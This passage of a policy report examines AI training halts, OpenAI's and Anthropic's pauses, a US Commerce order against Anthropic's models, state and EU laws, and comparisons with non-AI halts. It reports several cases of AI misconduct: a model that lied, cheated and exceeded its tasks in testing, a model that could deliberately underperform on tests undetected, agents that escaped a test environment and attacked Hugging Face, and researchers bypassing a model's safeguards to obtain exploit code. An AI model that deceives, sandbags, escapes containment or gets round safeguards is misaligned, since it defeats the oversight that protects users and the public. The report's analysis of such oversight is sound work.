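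OpenAI set no end date for the halt. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, which suggests that the halt lasted less than two months, unless the company had finished training that model before the halt began.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, news organisations reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and had expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet safety standards.

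The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as a delay. "Cancelled" seems more accurate because OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2, although the company may have reused much of the work. The distinction matters because only a delayed model still has an exit condition to meet.

The framework could have blocked the release, though the reports do not identify a rule that did. Before OpenAI releases a model with High or Critical abilities, it must have adequate safeguards against the model itself causing severe harm, and deception counts under the framework as evidence that a model is misaligned. On that reading, both a written rule and the company's own judgement supported withholding the model.

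This decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the August slowdown, because OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to sell within weeks. However, customers don't want an agent that lies to them and ignores instructions, so releasing it could have hurt OpenAI's business as well as being dangerous. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a model that works well for customers but is dangerous for some other reason.

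The wait may have produced a better model. In December the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of test runs, the lowest rate of any model compared. We can't tell how much the cancellation contributed to that low rate because we have no matching figure for GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What stopping cost

GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Axios noted that the original release date was unclear, so the delay could have been from a few days to several weeks. Businesses got access first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably set the company back about a month, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November.

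Monitoring expenses continue after a halt ends, so a developer under pressure could save money by quietly monitoring less. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the model activity being watched. The share varies a lot between tasks and does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. But the company also monitors the public version of Astra whenever the model uses tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged a "significant compute cost".

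The company also wrote that tighter security in its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. We therefore can't assign a value to G, the gain from continuing, in the simple test of when stopping is worthwhile.

OpenAI paused first, despite considerable competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were strong enough. Anthropic disclosed its own pause two weeks later, which Nolan described as the second by a leading developer. This is evidence against the view that no company will slow down before its rivals do, although OpenAI's pause was short enough that it risked losing little of its market.

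OpenAI also faced pressure to stop. B360 Nepal reported that more than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to urge a pause. TechSpot wondered how much Sanders had influenced the decision. After a public security failure, carrying on as normal would have damaged OpenAI's reputation more than usual, so the company had less to lose by pausing.

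OpenAI's commercial position looked weaker by the end of the year. In December, two weeks after Anthropic's record share sale, Fortune published *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The halts probably explain little of this, because they were brief and existing products stayed on sale. But a company falling behind may be less willing to halt again, as the laboratory race game suggested.

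### Did the framework work?

OpenAI has a good case that its commitment held up. The company wrote the first version in 2023, years before any of its models could do what Astra can. When a model came close to the threshold, OpenAI slowed down, told the public and the government, strengthened its security, and released the model with more safeguards than it would otherwise have had. Anthropic's pledge never reached the point of requiring a pause.

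The case against treating the halts as evidence that such commitments hold up is that OpenAI controlled every step. It ran the tests, chose when to announce the rating, decided which work could continue, judged the safeguards and set the restart date. If it had kept the largest run going throughout August, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. They could see product releases and read the company's reports, but they had no independent record of what its computers were doing.

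The second reading is the better guide to how OpenAI would behave under more pressure. The framework influenced the company in August, but only for a few weeks, while staff built safeguards within their reach. Two of the most far-reaching stops, the two-week pause and the September halt, followed incidents that had embarrassed the company, and the framework did not clearly require either. Nobody knows what OpenAI would do if a model crossed the threshold without any public incident and adequate safeguards were a year away. Six days after Astra's release, the company itself called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

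### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outsiders can check so little that employees are most likely to be the ones who reveal that a halt was not real or ended too soon. The *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible violation internally and ask for a summary of test results, with some limits for sensitive information. It does not give employees a right to take their concerns to an outside evaluator.

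On 9 October, two weeks after the second halt began, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the manner of communication with the nonprofit METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

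The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, especially about a model that can find unknown security flaws, and nothing published connects the dismissals to the training halts. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The messages could have that effect whichever account is true. An employee who sees a paused run restart too early now has reason to fear being fired for telling an evaluator like METR.

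## Government orders and laws that bind AI developers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two newest and most capable models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. None of the voluntary pauses at Anthropic or OpenAI took a model away from paying customers. But the government had never published a rule about when it would step in, so Anthropic could not have prepared for the order or known what would end it. California has taken almost the opposite approach, with a law that makes large developers follow their own published safety frameworks but lets them decide what to promise. The fines are small.

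### Ninety minutes to comply

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

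Officials say they first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it refused, an account that Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave the company roughly 90 minutes, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

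If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed an order to do much the same thing. The main difference was the sanction. Gizmodo reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could hardly have kept a public product running unnoticed, so in the simple test of when stopping is worthwhile, the chance of a sanction was close to one.

### A weak legal basis and no published trigger

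In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export rules meant to keep American products away from foreign military intelligence services, and did not mention the Amazon findings. The Commerce Department often sends companies such private letters, for example to block sales of chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this one's breadth unprecedented.

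The order's legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

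Anthropic also had a good factual argument, because every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code from the Amazon report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter. The government still had some reason for caution, because Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Fable has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a small gap in them might have led to a larger one.

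Anthropic had no hearing, like the irrigation districts that challenged California's 2015 water notices. But it complied with the order first and argued afterwards, sending senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to Fortune (2026). The districts could wait for a court to rule because ignoring a notice was not an offence, whereas Anthropic would have risked prosecution if it had kept the models running and a court had later upheld the order.

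Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the directive arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that no such review was required. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

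Without a published trigger, it was also hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, celebrated the order online. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but officials could have answered that suspicion more easily if they had committed to a test in advance.

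### What ended the order and what it cost

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again after Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day.

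By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also made three commitments to the government: to look for and address security risks, to work with officials on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which creates a sort of conditional halt rule for one company. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and provides no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

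Anthropic's two statements give no figure for lost sales. The models were offline for about 18 days, just after their launch and while the company was preparing to list its shares. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that estimated the effect on the listing, raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion during the ban to about $720 billion after it ended, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one firm's forecasts, not measured losses, but they suggest that a long ban was a greater risk to investors than the 18 days offline. Anthropic listed in November, the median month in FutureSearch's revised forecast.

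Some burdens will last longer. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, which annoys customers. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and significant computing power.

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, on the day it was partially relaxed, OpenAI announced that it would at first limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. It may have had its own reasons to be careful, but it had also just seen what could happen to a developer that refused.

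The administration has since written a framework for such cases. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised it in early August but declined to publish it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. An unpublished rule can still bind the companies that have seen it, but the public can't tell whether officials apply it consistently or whether it requires a halt.

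### California makes developers keep their own rules

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, legally binds large developers to their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). Each developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it decides whether those safeguards are good enough. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

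The law does not require the framework to include a commitment to halt. A company can promise to stop training at a certain threshold, or only that senior staff will review the matter. Because a promise to stop would bind the company, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework.

Developers can also separate their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's commitment to halt seems to rest on its voluntary Preparedness Framework, not on the document it wrote for legal compliance. In December 2025, Anthropic similarly published a separate compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary documents are also frameworks under SB 53, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. No court has ruled on this argument,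 but OpenAI's description of its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach would support it.

California law prohibits a developer from quietly breaking a commitment in its framework, but allows it to withdraw one, as Anthropic did in February. A company can change its framework at any time, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer's framework requires a halt at a certain threshold, and tests on 1 March suggest that its new model will cross it within weeks. The developer could remove the halt on 2 March, continue training, and publish the change and its justification on 1 April. It would not need anyone's permission, though it could not make a materially false statement about its compliance in the meantime.

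SB 53 may also miss some important models because it covers only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training such as reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Mythos and Fable could still exceed the threshold. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above it, but the law requires its framework to cover only those models. The legislature anticipated this problem and required the state's technology department to review the definition every year from January 2027 and recommend changes.

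SB 53's whistleblower protections may do more to expose a false halt than its fines do to prevent one. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report their employer to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law, including by violating its own framework. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

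However, this protection does not mention outside evaluators. An OpenAI researcher who saw a paused run restart too early could safely report it to the Attorney General, but would not clearly be protected for telling METR. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and, under the deal Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, $3 million for later ones.

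Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Audits could provide the outside check that the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic lacked. An auditor who could compare a company's training records with its framework might notice a run that continued when it should have paused.

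An annual audit would still come too late to stop such a run, since a halt of a few weeks could begin and end between audits. It might deter a breach if the company expected the auditor to find records of the run, though that will depend largely on how independent the auditors are.

### Complaints and a lawsuit

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. Its February 2026 complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. When a company writes its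 own rule loosely, a court may have trouble finding a breach.

The September complaint was simpler. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said it had not done so for its Astra models. Checking whether a document exists is easier than checking whether a safeguard is adequate, so SB 53 should be best at enforcing promises of this kind. No fine under the law has come to light from either complaint.

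In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of AI agents attacking Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days in July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If the allegations are right, they expose a problem for any halt rule, because a company can't stop an activity it doesn't know is happening.

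The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. These laws are much older than SB 53 and offer the state a stronger remedy. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can recover a fine, but here Bonta is asking for an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to change or stop what it is doing. A company that disobeys an injunction risks contempt, as Alcoa did when it missed the deadline in its consent decree.

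In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured people it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. If a court accepts that such untrue assurances can be unlawful, developers will have to be more careful about what they claim, whether or not the claim appears in a formal framework.

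### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating on a similar theory. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and change how the company designs its models.

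The FTC does not need a new AI law for this, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have is an easy case. A pledge to pause training is harder, for several reasons:

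- Customers may not choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to stop training under certain conditions, although some businesses and government buyers might.
- A promise about the future is not false merely because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep it, or if it claimed to be following a policy that it had already broken.
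- Anthropic announced the withdrawal of its pledge before any model had required a pause, so customers could take the change into account.

The theory would therefore work best against a company that falsely claims to have halted, but it would not stop a company from publicly dropping its promise.

Even if the FTC won such a case, it usually could not fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It would normally obtain an order against repeating the conduct, and could then seek penalties if the company violated that order. Facebook, for example, agreed to an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order could make an AI developer's safety promises much more expensive to break, but only after the developer had already broken one. So far the FTC has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of anything, and the reported subjects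 of its inquiry do not include pause pledges.

### What the European Union can do

The EU has stronger formal powers than any American state. Its AI Act (2024) has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act could cover a Claude model that SB 53 does not.

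The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers can also offer commitments during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding. Unlike the commitments that ended the June order, these would rest on a published law and a formal decision that the developer could challenge in court.

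The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a legally backed pause commitment. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, within limits set by the code, so they still have considerable control over when they must pause. But the Commission can question their judgement, which no outsider could do under the companies' voluntary policies.

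### Fines and revenue

The largest fines vary greatly relative to a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or about $1.6 million an hour. The company has grown since, so it could now earn back each fine faster than the table shows.

| Law | Largest fine | Amount at $14 billion a year | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
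| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 38 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a later violation | $3 million | Just under 2 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | $420 million | 11 days |

A developer of this size would normally earn about $269 million in a week. If halting for that week cost it even 0.4 percent of those sales, the halt would be more expensive than a single California fine. The Attorney General might argue that each day of a prohibited training run is a separate violation, although SB 53 does not say so. Fines for thirty days would then total $30 million, still less than the company earns in a day.

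California's legislature amended the bill to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. A $10 million fine would have equaled a little over six hours of revenue, so the cut probably made little difference to the largest developers. It matters more to a company just above the $500 million threshold, for which $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue and $10 million would have been 2 percent.

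The EU's maximum fine is large enough to influence a decision about a short halt, but the Commission has to prove a breach and may settle for much less, as the EPA usually does. The Commission's power to remove a model from the market is probably the stronger threat. The Commerce Department got what it wanted from Anthropic in June by similar means, without imposing a fine.

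## Why some halts held and others did not

Wells Fargo, the Klamath Irrigation District and, in June 2026, Anthropic all obeyed a public authority's order, although the district held out for a few days. In each case the authority decided whether the condition was met and could badly hurt an operator that refused. The other operators broke the rule, withdrew it, or followed it in ways that outsiders cannot fully check. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for the two irrigation groups of August 2022 because only one backed down.

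| Case | Who measures the trigger | Who can stop the activity | Sanction against gain | Who may rewrite the rule | Who decides on restart | Can an injured party complain? | Did the operator stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California drought orders | State board, partly from users' own reports | Users; the board through fines or courts | Weak in 2015, stronger since | Board, within state law | Board | Yes, to the board | Some did; often unknown |
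| Shasta ranchers | State board, from a river gauge | The ranchers; a court, after a final order | $4,000, below the gain | Board, within state law | Board | Yes; two tribes did | No, pumped for eight days |
| Klamath Irrigation District | Federal bureau, from the lake level | The district | $20 million in aid, including neighbours' | Bureau, within federal law | Bureau | Yes, in court | Yes, after about four days |
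| Clean Air Act settlements | EPA, often from company data | The company; a court | Penalties about 23 percent of estimated gains | Court | Rarely arises, as plants keep running | Yes, citizens can sue | Rarely had to; ASARCO finished its upgrade on time |
| Abbott | Abbott, which reports to the FDA | Abbott, the FDA or a court | Up to $5 million a year, plus the threat of closure | Court | FDA | Indirectly, through regulators or whistleblowers | Closed in 2022; no known stop under the decree |
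| Wells Fargo | Federal Reserve, from a standard filing | The bank; the Fed through further limits | No set fine, but a threat to the whole business | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Yes, but cannot enforce the cap | Yes, stayed under the cap for seven years |
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reputation only | Anthropic's board | Anthropic | No formal route | Never had to; withdrew the pledge, later chose short pauses |
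| OpenAI's halts | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mostly reputation | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, to California's Attorney General | Partly, by its own account |
| US order to Anthropic | Commerce Department, with no published test | Anthropic, under threat of prosecution | Criminal and civil penalties against about 18 days of sales | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | A customer harmed by the halt sued | Yes, within hours |

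The evidence for the voluntary AI halts comes mostly from the companies themselves. On 1 September, for example, OpenAI wrote that it was still holding back some smaller training runs, but named nobody outside the company who could confirm this. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that two OpenAI leaders later said, in an essay that also named no outside verifier, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is much less certain how complete the halts were, but they probably happened, since many employees could contradict a false claim and California is already suing OpenAI over allegedly misleading assurances.

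### Measurement and strict wording

Strict wording did little by itself. In its 2015 letters, California ordered farmers to stop immediately, but the board often could not show which farmers had to. OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development", yet some work on Astra continued. The Wells Fargo order gave the bank some leeway from quarter to quarter, but compliance was easy to check, and the order held for seven years.

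The Shasta ranchers are the main exception to the idea that outside measurement makes a halt work. A river gauge showed whether the flow met the State Water Board's minimum. The ranchers' association had previously worked with the local watermaster to adjust its pumping in real time and support that flow (State Water Board, 2022). When the ranchers turned on their pumps, the gauge showed the effect within a day. In Western Livestock Journal's *Legal Ledger*, Rick Lemos recalls that officials told the ranchers to shut off the pumps "and we said no". The board knew about the breach almost at once but had no easy way to end it.

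An operator can also cheat an outside monitor. Gizmodo reported that the industrial company Oxbow shut down some of its kilns when the wind blew towards an air quality monitor, which then recorded less sulphur dioxide. At other times, the plant ran as usual. Regulators may have to enforce measurement rules before they can enforce a halt. In 2025 the State Water Resources Control Board issued a cease-and-desist order against another Shasta water user partly for breaking the rules on measuring diversions.

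Outside measurement is therefore most useful for showing others whether a halt happened, which is still unclear in Abbott's case. Whether the operator keeps the commitment depends more on what happens after a bad reading.

### The size and speed of the sanction

Wallace (2022) reported in *Water wars continue in Shasta, Klamath watersheds* that the two irrigation groups faced very different threats. The Klamath district could lose its federal aid within days. The Shasta ranchers faced only a draft order, and the State Water Board said the larger daily fine would apply only if the board adopted it.

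By the manager's account, the aid in the Klamath case was worth only a fraction of the farming income, so the case does not show that a sanction must exceed the whole gain to work. Besides the threat to its neighbours, the district may have doubted that it could keep the canal open for the rest of the season.

A sanction can also deter before anyone collects it. California's newer law might have stopped the Shasta ranchers even if the board had still taken three months to impose the fine. For that, they would have had to know in August that a large fine was already building up and that the board would probably demand it. ASARCO's penalty was late and far smaller than the gain.

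Wells Fargo's compliance is harder to explain this way, because the order it obeyed was costly but set no fine. The bank probably complied because a breach would have delayed its release from the order. A regulator with lasting power over a business may not need a large fixed fine to make it comply.

Complaints from the people harmed did not make sanctions come sooner. Bacher (2022), in *Shasta River Diversion Defies State Law, by Karuk and Yurok Nations*, published the two tribes' demand for immediate action, made soon after a mudslide killed all the fish in a 60-mile stretch of the Klamath. The tribes could not turn off the pumps themselves, and the board imposed its fine that December. Anger over the fine helped produce a stronger law two years later.

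### Exemptions and rewritten rules

Most operators looked for permission to continue before they considered defying an order. Delta farmers switched to older water rights, cities renegotiated their sewer deadlines, and Alcoa asked a court to change its dates. Even the Shasta ranchers first petitioned for an exception, though they announced the breach 12 days later, before the board had answered (KHSU, 2022).

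Anthropic could avoid a halt more easily because it could amend its rule on its own. Its policy's changelog lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign, since California's water officials changed their method for the Delta seven times in about a year. But the farmers who had to stop could only comment on those changes.

According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member described the company's old trigger as tying itself to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him there and told them to ignore his later pleas for release, but Anthropic had nobody outside the company to enforce its commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers considered the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

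Two groups of irrigators did openly defy their orders. Their cattle or crops were at risk within days or weeks, and an exemption was either slow or unavailable. OpenAI does not fit the pattern very well either, because it kept its halt rule while Astra approached the threshold. But it had less need to change the rule, since it also decided what the rule required.

Open requests and open defiance are easier to see than secret breaches, which could be more common than either. Some of the Californians who never answered the board, for example, may have kept pumping without any right to the water. The cases therefore support only the claim that operators who act openly usually try to change the rule first.

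### When other people need the product

Food Safety News reported that by May 2022 the formula shortage was "fueling outrage among consumers and politicians". According to Food Safety Magazine, the FDA announced looser rules on imports and production on the same day the government filed the decree. But production still stopped for 107 days, so the shortage did not simply override the safety concerns.

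The same pressure appeared in milder forms elsewhere. The Fed excluded emergency business loans from Wells Fargo's cap during the pandemic, and the Commerce Department restored trusted partners' access to Anthropic's Mythos model before it restored public access to Fable.

Klamath farmers also needed their water, but the Bureau of Reclamation did not give way. Federal law protected the fish that needed the same water, and losing one district's potato crop would not cause a national shortage. Authorities seem to cut halts short when the need is widespread, substitutes are scarce and the public would blame them for the shortage.

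An outside authority can face pressure to end a halt early, just as an operator can, and political change can be one source of that pressure. Wells Fargo shed seven enforcement actions in the first five months of 2025 after years of slow progress, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*. The new administration that took office that January may have contributed, but Michael Barr's support for ending the cap suggests that politics was not the only reason.

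This pattern is mildly encouraging for AI developers, because a pause in training delays a model that no customer depends on yet, so the public has less reason to demand an end to the pause. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or security teams already use would give the public more reason to demand a reversal, as closing the formula plant did.

### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

These cases left detailed records because they were disputed or the operator was large, so the sample probably leaves out smooth halts and unnoticed breaches. It is also impossible to separate causes that occur together using these cases. The Fed measured Wells Fargo's assets, controlled the rule and decided when the cap ended, and the bank's compliance does not show which of these mattered most.

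Broader studies, such as *Profiting from Pollution* and Shimshack and Ward's work on paper mills, provide some of the missing evidence on fines. Without a sample, it is still impossible to estimate how often operators comply, and the relative importance of the patterns is uncertain. Simpler findings are little affected, since one Shasta case is enough to show that an operator may continue a breach that everybody can see.

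Another difference is that Abbott, ASARCO and Wells Fargo accepted their terms after regulators accused them of wrongdoing, while AI developers wrote their pledges voluntarily. This could bias the comparison in either direction. A company with a poor record may be less inclined to obey than most, but regulators watch it more closely. The EPA, for instance, inspects repeat offenders more often and fines them more heavily.

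The drought orders avoid this problem because they apply to anyone whose water right is junior enough, whatever their record. Downey Brand's *State Water Board Issues Sweeping Water Right Curtailment Order in 2022* (2022) describes a warning letter sent to about 20,000 right holders in March, 11 weeks before the board acted in the Delta. Compliance among ordinary users was still patchy or hard to establish. The leading AI developers also face more legal scrutiny than when they made their pledges. The objection lowers confidence only a little.

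#### Dangerous capability is harder to measure

The difficulty of measurement is a more serious problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

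Even a change that large may be a poor trigger because, as Kaplan points out, loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's data, GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A limit on loss alone would treat the two models as equal. It could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the results directly.

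AI models, unlike rivers, can also react to the test. Oxbow's managers had to watch the wind to fool a monitor, whereas GPT-6 Astra, when researchers told it to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

The older cases were more complicated than they look. California's board lost its record fine because it could not prove how much water had been available, and it never determined who in the Delta was exempt. A halt rule also requires checking separately whether the trigger has been met and whether the work has stopped. Checking whether the work has stopped should be much easier, because training a large model requires many computers to run for weeks.

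Outsiders are getting better access as well. ABC News reported that METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements did not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

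This objection gives strong reason to doubt that a rule based on capability will trigger a halt at the right time. It matters less for rules based on events, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, though a developer can miss such events too, as OpenAI did in July.

#### Rivals that no regulator can stop

Wells Fargo lost business mainly to American banks, which the Fed or other American regulators could also restrain. No American regulator can halt a Chinese AI developer. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that companies and countries alike faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow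 down without regulators' help.

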